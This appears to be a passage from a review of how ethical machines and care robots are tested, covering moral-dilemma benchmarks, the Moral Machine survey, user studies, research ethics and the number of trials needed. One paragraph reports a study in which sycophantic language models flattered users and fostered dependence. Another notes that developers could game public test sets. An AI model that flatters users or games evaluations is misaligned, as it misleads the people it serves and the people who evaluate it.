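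A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how this works. The object is either an heirloom worth 30 to the owner or an old coat worth 2. The robot is worth 10 and will burn if it goes in. It has three possible actions:

- **Fetch the object.** The reward is 30 − 10 = 20 for the heirloom and 2 − 10 = −8 for the coat.
- **Leave it.** The reward is 0.
- **Ask the owner, then fetch only an heirloom.** The delay costs 3, so the reward is 17 for the heirloom and −3 for the coat.

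If *p* is the probability that the object is the heirloom, the expected rewards are:

fetch = 20*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 28*p* − 8

leave = 0

ask = 17*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 3

When *p* is 0.5, fetching is worth 6 and asking is worth 7, so the robot asks. It would leave the object if *p* were below 0.15 and fetch it without asking if *p* were above 0.625. If the fire spreads faster and the penalty for delay is 5, asking at *p* = 0.5 is worth only 5, so the robot fetches the object without asking.

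The robot has resolved the dilemma only in the sense that it has found the action with the highest expected reward. The designer had already settled the moral question by deciding that the robot was worth 10 and the coat 2. The best action can also become too hard to compute, which Nallur says greatly limits how complex a situation the agent can handle.

### The case for dilemmas as benchmarks

A tester can put a written dilemma to any machine, as often as necessary, without endangering anyone. In *Cake, death, and trolleys*, Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) argue that regulators and engineers need a way to compare machines that follow different ethical theories in different kinds of work, and that some dilemmas can provide it. They also expect manufacturers to keep their programs secret. A tester who cannot read the code can still infer from a machine's choices which values it puts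 first.

One example is a lorry that can take control from its driver when there are people in the road. This would stop a terrorist from driving into a crowd, but it would also let robbers stop the lorry by standing in front of it. The facts the system considers before it overrides the driver, and what it does next, indicate how it reasons.

Bjørgen and colleagues call this a machine ethics dilemma, because it arises only when the decision-maker is a machine. They also recommend common-sense dilemmas such as cake or death, which are easy for people and hard for machines. They consider philosophers' dilemmas less useful, because they don't expect a machine to weigh ethical theories against each other. Its developers will have chosen a theory beforehand, or it will have learned some other way to tell right from wrong. The trolley problem, the dilemma that builders use most, is one of these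 philosophers' dilemmas.

### A score without an answer key

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using moral dilemmas as benchmarks for machines. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data plus a way of measuring performance on it. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. A program that classifies a photograph labelled "cat" as "dog" is wrong, but a moral dilemma has no such label to check the machine's answer against.

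Philosophers instead use these cases to look for a principle that explains why people react differently to them. Many people who would steer the trolley towards one man would be appalled if a surgeon killed a healthy patient and gave the organs to five others, although both acts kill one person to save five. As LaCroix points out, this contrast doesn't establish which action is correct in either case.

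Researchers who want a score must therefore get their labels from somewhere else, often from surveys. The score measures how closely a machine agrees with average opinion. LaCroix worries that once a field accepts this substitute for moral truth as its standard, researchers will find it harder to see why the substitute fails. In *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that attempts to benchmark the ethics of AI systems fail and will continue to fail.

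This is a strong argument against ranking machines by their trolley scores. It is weaker against cake or death, where nobody disputes the answer. It also doesn't rule out using a dilemma to find out what a machine values, as with the lorry, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have some proper uses in machine ethics.

### How the question shaped the Moral Machine's answers

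The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Each visitor judges 13 scenes in which a driverless car is about to crash, choosing between two outcomes that kill different people or animals. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports some 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers left out options such as slowing down and stopping safely so that every choice would be hard.

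The team calculated how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) summarises the results. Being human rather than a pet raised the chance by 58 percentage points, being in the larger group by 51, and being young rather than old by 49. High social status added 35 points, and being a woman added 12.

The project began as a description of what people prefer. But LaCroix notes that, within a month of publishing the results, three team members proposed a voting system that could use the data to automate ethical decisions. Awad and colleagues are more cautious in their 2020 article, writing that policy experts should regulate these trade-offs and that the responses alone are not enough to program a car.

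Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine's two-way choice had created some of the preferences it appeared to measure. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to a survey that forced the same kind of choice or to one that also let them treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those given the third option chose to treat men and women equally.

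The choice between a child and an elderly person shows how much the wording of the third option matters. The last row of the table comes from *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), a study of 102 people.

| Third option offered | Save the young | Third option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| none (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 96.1% | – |
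| treat their lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| do nothing, choose at random or alternate (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, average of the three) | 58.8% | 41.2% |

A car that always spared the child would agree with the majority in the first and last rows but not in the middle two. The samples differ, so wording may not explain every difference in the table. But a difference in samples cannot explain the largest drop, from 96.1 to 22.2 per cent, because participants were randomly assigned.

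In its reply, the Moral Machine team points out that the first two options in that study mention killing and the third does not. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The team also had unpublished data from sliders, which visitors could use to correct the preferences the website inferred from their choices. The midpoint of each slider meant treating both groups equally. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preference for saving the young remained strong, but the preference for saving people of high status was replaced by a preference for equal treatment. However, the sliders started at the inferred preference, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that users may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made.

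"Equally" also leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman argue that most people want impartiality, meaning that personal features should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for swerving but doesn't settle whether the car should swerve. In their study, 76 per cent of answers favoured the impartial option when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant a random choice, and 61 per cent when it meant alternating between victims. A programmer has to pick one of these rules, and the Moral Machine's main survey offered none of them.

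### Imagined choices and real ones

All these answers concern imaginary crashes. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared an imaginary choice with one that participants believed was real. Some participants faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They were told that the five were about to get a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. The equipment was fake. Of those who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who only read about the situation said they would.

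The participants' answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press the button, though they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. In a 2019 commentary, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene objected that the study was based on a misunderstanding of what trolley dilemmas do best, which in their view is to reveal how people think. The experiment also involved mice and a non-lethal shock, so it can't show how much people's answers about dying pedestrians would differ from what they would actually do.

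Awad and colleagues respond differently to the complaint that stated preferences don't match real actions. They want to know what people consider best "from the comfort of an armchair", because engineers can program a car in advance and needn't copy a frightened driver's reflexes. That is a good reason to ignore reflexes, but it applies less well to the mouse study, where people stood in front of the cages and faced a simple choice that somebody had explained to them. The participants there were more willing to sacrifice one for five than people who answered from an armchair, and a survey can't settle which group judged better. Awad and colleagues cite some evidence that the Moral Machine's results hold up when researchers present the scenes differently, for instance in virtual reality, but say the question needs more work.

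### Crashes without a dilemma

A trolley-style crash requires a car that is going too fast near a crossing, brakes that fail, and pedestrians who stand still. Awad and colleagues concede that this is extremely rare, but argue that a single case could badly damage public trust. LaCroix describes a fatal crash with a different cause. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Its software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to person to other object, and made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings, errors that the ability to resolve trolley problems would not have prevented.

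Awad and colleagues also describe a version of the problem that arises on every journey. A car driving between a lorry and a cyclist has to leave more room on one side or the other, and each choice shifts a little risk. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but almost all the people still killed under B are cyclists. A tester would find this difference by measuring how much room the car leaves over many miles, but could miss it by presenting the car with a choice between two victims.

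### Ordinary cases for care robots

In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) apply the dilemma method to everyday care. They propose seven scenarios based on the research literature and informal conversations with care workers, elderly patients and their families. Two are the closed bathroom door and the refused medicine, which they later simulated. In three others, a relative or doctor makes a video call through a robot that can be driven around the building, and the camera may show other residents or a visitor who doesn't want to be seen. In another, a robot is watching a sleeping patient from across the room, because the patient doesn't want it close, when it can no longer detect any movement.

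In the remaining scenario, a monitoring robot follows a resident, Mrs Byrne, who visits a bedridden neighbour, Mr Kelly. If the robot follows her in, it films Mr Kelly in his own bedroom. If it stays outside, it won't detect anything that happens to her. It could wait for as long as such visits usually last and then go in, or call a care worker. A call protects both residents, but it may take the worker away from someone who needs help more.

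The right waiting time is as open to dispute as the trolley problem. Ramanayake and Nallur say that the expected behaviour will depend on the context and on the care home's policies. But they also identify facts that ought to affect the decision, and a tester can change these one at a time:

| What the tester changes | How the robot's behaviour should change |
|---|---|
| Mrs Byrne is frail or has a failing memory | it acts sooner |
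| a care worker is free and close by | it calls rather than going in |
| the only care worker is busy with another patient | it is slower to call |
| Mr Kelly has agreed to be filmed | it has less reason to stay outside |

People who disagree about whether the robot should wait ten minutes or thirty can still agree that it shouldn't wait longer for a frail resident than for a healthy one. If it does, it has failed, and a tester can see this without an agreed waiting time. This test avoids part of LaCroix's objection, though somebody still has to decide which facts matter and whether each should lengthen or shorten the wait.

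The scenarios are also closer to a robot's daily work than a runaway trolley is, and they allow more than two responses. Ramanayake and Nallur don't report how often each situation occurs, so a robot's results on the seven can't be used to estimate how often it would go wrong in a year. They warn that a robot that handles all seven has shown only a limited ethical ability, and that developers could use such a list to avoid their wider responsibilities. Since the list is public, a developer could program in seven answers. A tester could catch this by making Mrs Byrne frail and checking whether the robot still waits as long.

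## How is an ethical machine tested with people, and what have such tests found?

People can help test an ethical machine in three ways. They can use it, judge what it did, or supply the standard of correctness that a tester compares it with. For example, before anyone builds a care robot, nurses might supply the standard by explaining when they would want it to call them about a refused tablet. None of these roles can replace another. If a patient enjoys the robot's company, that doesn't show the robot was right not to tell the nurses that he had refused his tablets.

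| Participants' job | Usual design | Typical sample | What researchers measure | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use the machine | one or more sessions, sometimes compared with a human doing the same task | 5 to 20 people for a physical robot, several hundred for a task on a screen | ratings, speech and gaze, whether people follow advice | a hidden operator, novelty, loss of participants |
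| judge the machine | a written story or a video, often with details varied at random | a few dozen to about 1,000 | blame, permissibility, what the machine should do | wording, imaginary stakes, reliance on one story |
| supply the standard | a survey, an interview or a group discussion | 20 to about 100 | choices and the reasons for them | restricted answers, the choice of scenarios |

In some studies of the first kind, a hidden researcher chooses what the robot says. These are called "Wizard of Oz" studies, after the man behind the curtain in the children's story. Researchers can use them to study people's reactions before they have finished the robot's software, but any tact the robot shows may be the operator's. People may also react with delight or alarm simply because they are meeting a robot. This novelty effect may fade after they have lived with one for a few weeks.

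### A robot between patient and caregiver

Parkinson's disease can cause facial masking, a loss of control over the muscles that show emotion. Caregivers may mistake a patient's blank face for apathy or dishonesty. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, propose a robot to protect the dignity of both people when a conversation goes wrong. *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's summary of the project, describes two components. An ethical adaptor looks for moments when the patient feels shame and the caregiver shows too little empathy, and responds with gestures. An ethical governor uses both words and gestures when someone breaks a rule of acceptable conduct.

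To evaluate the governor, the team filmed acted scenes with a Nao robot, showed the videos to people aged 60 or over, and interviewed them about whether the robot behaved appropriately. The summary doesn't mention any participants with Parkinson's disease. The participants also judged the robot without using it, so the study can't show how a patient feels when a robot interrupts.

The interviews still revealed a fault in the design. According to *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), participants thought the robot's most appropriate intervention was making sure the patient followed safety requirements. But the robot addressed only the patient in all four videos, and participants wanted it to alert the caregiver discreetly and let the caregiver put things right. The robot was meant to protect the patient's dignity, yet it corrected the patient in front of the caregiver.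 The builders could have missed this problem in software simulations, because the governor was following their rules.

Researchers at Tufts University, the project's partner, did recruit patients. In *Are Robots Ready for Administering Health Status Surveys?*, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2015) tested whether people with Parkinson's disease would discuss their health with a robot at all. A Nao robot asked each participant half the questions in a standard survey about living with the disease, and a graduate student in occupational therapy asked the other half. The researchers varied who went first and limited the student to the survey questions, fixed opening and closing remarks, and 48 phrases that the robot could also say, such as "That sounds difficult". Participants then rated each interviewer on 41 items.

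The participants reacted well to the robot but preferred the student. The robot maintained their dignity as well as the student did, which is encouraging for a future mediator, but the study had limits. The student had to follow a script, so she couldn't respond as she normally would. A hidden operator controlled the robot. None of the participants reported having interacted with a robot before, so novelty may have affected their ratings. The researchers also excluded 4 of the 17 interviews because the robot malfunctioned. This makes sense for comparing two interviewers, but patients at home would have to deal with the malfunctions. With 13 people left, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in dignity.

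### Following a machine's advice

A larger experiment measured what people do with a machine's moral advice. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, had 428 people play drone operators in an online simulation. In one version, toxic gas is spreading from a chemical factory and the drone can deliver gas masks to only one place. In the other, the operator must shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reaches a football stadium, and the wreckage may kill people on the ground. A typical rescue mission offered these options:

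| Option | Chance of success | People there | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 34 | 28.2 |
| B | 51% | 87 | 44.4 |
| C | 48% | 92 | 44.2 |

The last column is the chance multiplied by the number of people. B and C are almost equal by that measure, but an operator who most wants to save at least one person would choose A. The researchers picked the missions that had divided people most in a pretest.

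Each participant dealt with a human expert and an AI expert, in random order. For some participants the expert advised and they decided, while for the rest the expert decided and they could overrule it. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire that separates moral trust from trust in ability. They also asked how responsible each party was for the deaths, and recorded whether participants went along with the expert.

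The researchers had expected people to trust and follow the AI less than the human expert. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy, but they thought the AI more capable and accepted its recommendations and decisions more often. They held the AI less responsible than the human expert, and assigned part of the responsibility to its programmer and seller. A tester who had asked only about moral trust would have wrongly predicted that people would follow the human more often.

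Both experts were characters in the simulation, with portraits that looked equally trustworthy in a pretest. The experiment therefore shows how people treat advice labelled as coming from an AI, and doesn't test any particular machine's advice. Because the missions had no agreed answer, the experiment also can't show whether people were wise to accept the advice. The participants were 26 years old on average and came from a paid survey site. Another 141 people failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

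A machine can also change how its users treat other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with their users. They ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants talked to a model about a conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

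Satisfaction scores would therefore have favoured the adviser with the worse effect. A tester who read only the conversations might have noticed the flattery but couldn't have measured its effect on the user. Cheng and colleagues measured what people were willing to do, and a further study would be needed to find out how many actually apologised.

### Blaming the robot, the repairman or the programmer

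When participants only judge a machine, researchers can change a single detail of the story and see how opinions change. Wächter and Lindner did this in a small study of blame with 30 participants. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two experiments with 316 people, using a variant of the trolley problem. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and will crash, killing them all. A robot or a human at the scene can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for failing to do so.

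In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) review the studies that followed and report that people tend to hold humans and robots to similar norms when the death is a side effect of saving others, but not when the victim is used as a means. Blame differs more consistently in the human's favour, as people sympathise with a human who faces a terrible choice and make allowances that they don't make for a robot.

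Chen and Xie then asked what happens when a story mentions the people who programmed the robot. They gave each of 1,002 adults in the United States one of four versions of the mine story. In the first, a repairman decides, and in the second, an advanced repair robot does. The third has the same robot but adds that the company's engineers programmed it. In the fourth, participants were asked about the engineers' decision to program the robot to divert the train.

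| Who is judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The second and third rows describe the same robot doing the same thing. Participants could have guessed most of what the extra sentence told them, since somebody programs every robot, but approval was 9 to 10 percentage points lower with it. Chen and Xie suggest that people apply stricter moral rules once they notice a human choice behind the machine. Engineers, unlike a repairman at the scene, have time to reflect. This design also can't rule out that the sentence made participants think of the company and its interests.

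Both versions with engineers scored significantly lower than the plain robot on whether the train should be diverted. They differed from the repairman by 4.8 and 7.8 points on that question, but neither gap was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Most people in every group still favoured diverting the train. The choice of question also mattered, since 89 participants said both that the train should be diverted and that diverting it was impermissible.

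A builder who wants to report that most people approve of a robot's decision could therefore gain several points of approval by leaving the programmers out of the story. Mentioning them seems fairer, because people will ask who designed a real robot when it makes mistakes.

All 1,002 participants also judged a single situation. Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska instead used 42 dilemmas in *When I Choose for You*. Each of their 20 participants sat beside a research assistant who faced the dilemmas, such as whether to tell a dying patient the truth, and asked "What should I do?" each time. The participant chose between following a rule and seeking the best outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, the variance between dilemmas was almost seven times the variance between participants (1.943 against 0.285). The data are preliminary and involve no robot yet, but they suggest that a thousand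 people's answers to one dilemma can't show how the same people would answer another.

### Asking people to supply the standard

Care robots raise the question of when a machine may deceive someone. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 lay people online and 22 ethics experts about two cases. In one, an older adult sorting pills gets some wrong and becomes frustrated, and deception might keep her engaged. In the other, a child keeps losing at the board game Connect Four, and the other player could lose on purpose or let the child cheat.

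The lay people gave their own opinions, but the experts had to say what each of five ethical frameworks implied, so the study doesn't directly compare lay and expert opinion. The experts answered "uncertain" 22 per cent of the time about the pills and 38 per cent of the time about the game. The researchers left these answers out of the analysis. This makes the frameworks seem to give clear answers more often than the experts found they did, and a robot may still have to act in the uncertain cases.

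Lay people were significantly stricter about deceiving the older adult than the child when the adult got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row. The same was true under all of the five frameworks except social justice theory. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care, which puts relationships and the needs of dependent people first.

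That last result depends on very few people. The researchers used a test that counts only those who accepted deception in one case and rejected it in the other. For the ethics of care the p-value, the probability of a split at least this lopsided if neither case were really more acceptable, was 0.03125. In the exact form of the test, that is the value for six experts who all lean the same way:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03125

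For Kantian ethics the p-value was 0.0625, which corresponds to five experts. One more expert would have moved it below the 5 per cent threshold, so a designer shouldn't conclude that the two theories disagree about robots that deceive people over small mistakes.

Fixed answers in a survey can hide what people want, as the Moral Machine's did. For *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2017), Draper and Sorell held discussions with older people, family carers and professional carers about conflicts over how a robot should be used. Participants tended to agree that autonomy often comes first, but they favoured settling disagreements through compromise, persuasion and negotiation. Some suggested that the user and the provider could do this before the robot enters the home. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) were concerned that even a robot that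 monitors patients correctly could reduce the human contact patients need for comfort and trust.

Another approach is to let each user choose the machine's moral theory. Rautenbach and Keet designed a model called Genet for this purpose, but most users don't know the philosophical terms it relies on. In a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024) built three programs to work out a user's theory from simpler questions. The first used psychological questionnaires, the second short scenarios about values, and the third thought experiments. Twenty people tried them online. Seakgwa then compared the theory each program assigned with the user's answers to separate moral statements and scenarios.

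Users found all three programs acceptably easy to use, but the programs were equally inaccurate at classifying people. Even the questionnaires, which psychologists had already validated, didn't predict users' later moral judgements. Twenty people are too few to show that no such program could work, but the result raises the possibility that many people don't have a single moral theory. If so, a robot that follows the theory its owner picked at the start could later do things the owner condemns, and better questioning wouldn't prevent this.

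### The ethical Turing test and its critics

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In the Andersons' ethical version, a machine passes if enough of its answers match an ethicist's. This version is easy to run and produces a clear score, and the machine doesn't have to pretend to be human.

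In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object to judging moral machines by how well they imitate people. A machine can produce the right answers through deception or poor reasoning. Imitation can also set the standard too low. A care robot that forgot doses as often as a tired nurse would serve the patient badly even if it imitated people well, because a robot can keep an exact record of every dose. Arnold and Scheutz want designers to build reasoning that others can inspect and verify in advance, so that the machine's conduct is accountable.

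The point about accountability applies to the Andersons' version too. Suppose a care robot agrees with the ethicists in 19 cases out of 20, but in the twentieth it doesn't report that a patient has stopped taking his heart medicine. The family will want to know why, and they can't learn that from a score of 95 per cent. Ethicists' verdicts could still be part of an evaluation if the ethicists also assessed the machine's reasons.

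Agreement with ethicists is also weak evidence of how a machine will work with the people around it. The Andersons' early medical program advised nurses on whether to try again to persuade a patient who had refused treatment, and the nurses could ignore its advice. Nallur reports that it was a proof of concept that nobody tested with users in a real setting. Even if every ethicist had approved of its rules, only a trial on a ward could have shown whether nurses would follow its good advice, and whether they would stop thinking for themselves and follow its bad advice too.

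### What testers may do to people

Riek and Howard argue in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* that people should have the same rights and protections with robots that they normally have with one another. For tests, this means at least that participants should know what they are agreeing to, be able to stop, and leave no worse off.

A hidden operator makes full disclosure difficult, because participants who know about the operator may react to a person instead of a robot. The questions in the Parkinson's study covered depression, embarrassment in public and hallucinations, and someone might tell a machine things that they wouldn't want a stranger in the next room to hear. Briggs and colleagues had ethical approval and informed consent, recorded the interviews on video, and explained afterwards why they had done the study. Participants who know that researchers are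 recording them have less reason to feel betrayed by an operator. The same deception would be harder to defend in a private home, where a resident may forget the camera and confide in the robot.

Briggs and colleagues enrolled only people who could give informed consent, all of them cognitively intact. People with dementia may be unable to consent, or may forget a week later what they agreed to and what the robot is. A relative can consent for them, but researchers also need the person's assent, which is a continuing willingness to take part. It may show only in whether the person stays in the room or pushes the robot away. Ware, Rigaud and colleagues found in *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots* that professionals who use robots in geriatric care lack standardised ethical guidelines.

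*Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) includes a study in which Eva, a 30-centimetre talking robot, led music and conversation sessions in a care home. Eva could understand speech and reply by itself, but an operator could also control it. Caregivers proposed the residents they considered most suitable, and 11 people with dementia took part. Six attended no more than two of the six sessions, so the researchers concentrated on the other five participants. Choosing people who are likely to cope is considerate, but it leaves out the people a tester most needs to know about, those whom a robot might frighten or confuse.

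Testing with a similar but less vulnerable group avoids some of these problems. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* (Respess, Blalock and Lobaton) describes a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met a robot meant to support people with mild cognitive impairment. Such participants can say clearly what they dislike, but they can't show how someone with failing memory will understand a robot that offers emotional support. People with dementia can also contribute without being test subjects. In *Designing user centered policy for social robotics* (2026), members of the dementia community asked for more consultation with users and for policies that deal specifically with ageing and dementia.

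The risk of distress limits what researchers can test, even with healthy adults who can consent. In the sycophancy experiment, the conflicts were real, so a participant might have gone home less willing to make peace with a sister or a friend. Researchers who cause such an effect should explain it afterwards and check that the explanation worked.

For other questions, no form of consent would make a realistic test acceptable. A tester may not leave a resident on a bathroom floor to see when the robot comes in, or let a patient miss insulin to see whether the robot calls a nurse. The tester can instead stage the emergency with an actor or describe it in a story, but then the participants know, or soon suspect, that nobody is in danger.

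## What does each method cost, and how many trials can it run?

Tests with people cost money and take time, even where consent is no obstacle. Nallur argues for simulation on this basis, writing that user studies are "expensive to conduct on a large scale" and that simulations can provide "a first-level evaluation of the implementation". His claim is modest, since it leaves room for small user studies and a second level of evaluation. He gives no prices for either method.

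Nallur also writes in the survey that there is "no alternative to this expensive and careful experimentation" if we want reassurance that a robot's moral principles guide its behaviour. He is discussing Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid, which its builders tested with a second robot in place of a person. So by his account, a test can be expensive even without human participants. He thinks this expense is why builders so often settle for dilemmas.

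### What a trial costs

The cost of a test has a fixed part, which the tester pays once, and a part that grows with every trial:

total cost = fixed cost + number of trials × cost per trial

| Method | Fixed cost | Cost of each trial |
|---|---|---|
| user study with a physical robot | design, ethics review, programming the robot | participant's payment, staff time, use of the robot |
| online survey | design, ethics review, writing stories or filming the robot | participant's payment, the survey site's fee |
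| robots in place of people | building the arena, programming both robots | staff time, resetting the robots |
| software simulation | building the simulator and checking it against reality | computing |
| language-model agent in a text environment | writing the scenarios and the scoring rules | fees for running the model |

Payments to participants can be small. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), a laboratory study of how people respond when one robot presents itself as several characters, each participant received a $15 gift card for about an hour. The researchers recruited 45 people but excluded nine because the robot failed or the participants made mistakes in the questionnaires. If all 45 received the card, the payments came to $675, or $18.75 per usable participant. In *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking*, Ren et al. (2022) offered 38 people a €5 voucher each,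 a total of €190.

Staff time probably costs more than the payments. An experimenter in the *Sidekick* study explained the tasks, obtained consent and answered questions, so 45 sessions took at least 45 hours of work. At an invented wage of $30 an hour, that is $1,350, twice the payments.

Physical robots require this labour even when no participant is present. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) explain that testers can run few real robots at once, and someone often has to record each result and put the objects back. Most studies of robots that handle objects therefore report only 20 to 40 trials. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), an evaluator watched each real robot and filled in a questionnaire, while a program scored the simulated runs by checking,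 for example, whether the centre of an apple was close enough to the centre of a bin. A program could also check whether a care robot called the nurse within ten minutes, but not whether the call humiliated the patient, because a simulated patient has no feelings except those the programmer invents.

For language-model agents, the cost of each trial is mostly the fee for running the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) report 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 a run. They spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. A laboratory could not speed up a user study that much, because it would need hundreds of rooms, robots and experimenters.

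Running many tests is still expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that the most expensive of three models costs over $2,200 to run once through a single benchmark of programming tasks, and developers may repeat a benchmark dozens of times as they change an agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs and notes that many combinations of model, supporting software and benchmark are missing because the tests are expensive. These benchmarks cover skills such as coding and customer service, so their prices are only a rough guide to the cost of an ethical test.

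### How many trials a tester needs

Suppose a tester wants to show that a care robot fails to report a dangerous missed dose less than once in 100 times. If the robot's failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs this chance to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

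n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A rate of 1 in 100 requires 299 trials without a failure, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. The table shows what these trials cost at the cost rates above, assuming each hour with a participant provides one trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed | Payments at $15 each | Experimenter's time | Agent runs at $1.84 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $4,485 | 299 hours | $550 |
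| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $44,925 | 2,995 hours | $5,511 |

The second row would take one experimenter about 75 weeks at 40 hours a week. Actual studies are much smaller. The 84 studies covered in *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) had a median of 36 participants. *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) found an average of 44.7 participants and warned that studies can miss real effects if they lack statistical power.

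If a robot makes no mistakes with 36 people, the formula rules out only failure rates above about 8 per cent. Five runs without a mistake, the number Vanderelst and Winfield plotted for each experiment, rule out only rates above 45 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester learns less from thirty days with one patient than from one day with each of thirty patients, because a robot that misunderstands a patient's accent will do so every day. Identical runs of a deterministic simulation also count as a single trial.

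A trial must also give the machine a chance to fail. If a patient takes every tablet for a month, researchers don't learn whether the robot reports refusals. A simulated patient can refuse in every run, so simulation can save time as well as money.

Comparing two versions of a machine takes even more participants. Suppose the current robot makes a mistake with 10 per cent of patients and the tester wants to know whether a new version has reduced this to 5 per cent. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed for each version:

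n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The tester needs about 860 people, and paying them $15 each costs $12,900. A study that divided 36 people between the two versions would detect the improvement less than one time in ten.

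Large effects can be detected with far fewer people. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) estimates that 22 people would be enough to show, with 95 per cent power, that people are more willing to help a robot when it uses speech and body language. Failures that are already uncommon are harder to test, and they include those that matter most in an ethical machine, such as leaving a collapsed resident alone.

### 275 million miles

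Testing for extremely rare failures takes a very large number of trials, as driverless cars show. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same formula to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

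That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their actual death rate to within 20 per cent. The company would have to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would take longer to assess, because deaths would be rarer.

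Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Road tests can provide useful evidence about some harms, but not about deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other methods as well, and that even these may leave the cars' safety uncertain. Those methods could include simulators, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies, according to an account of the report by the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

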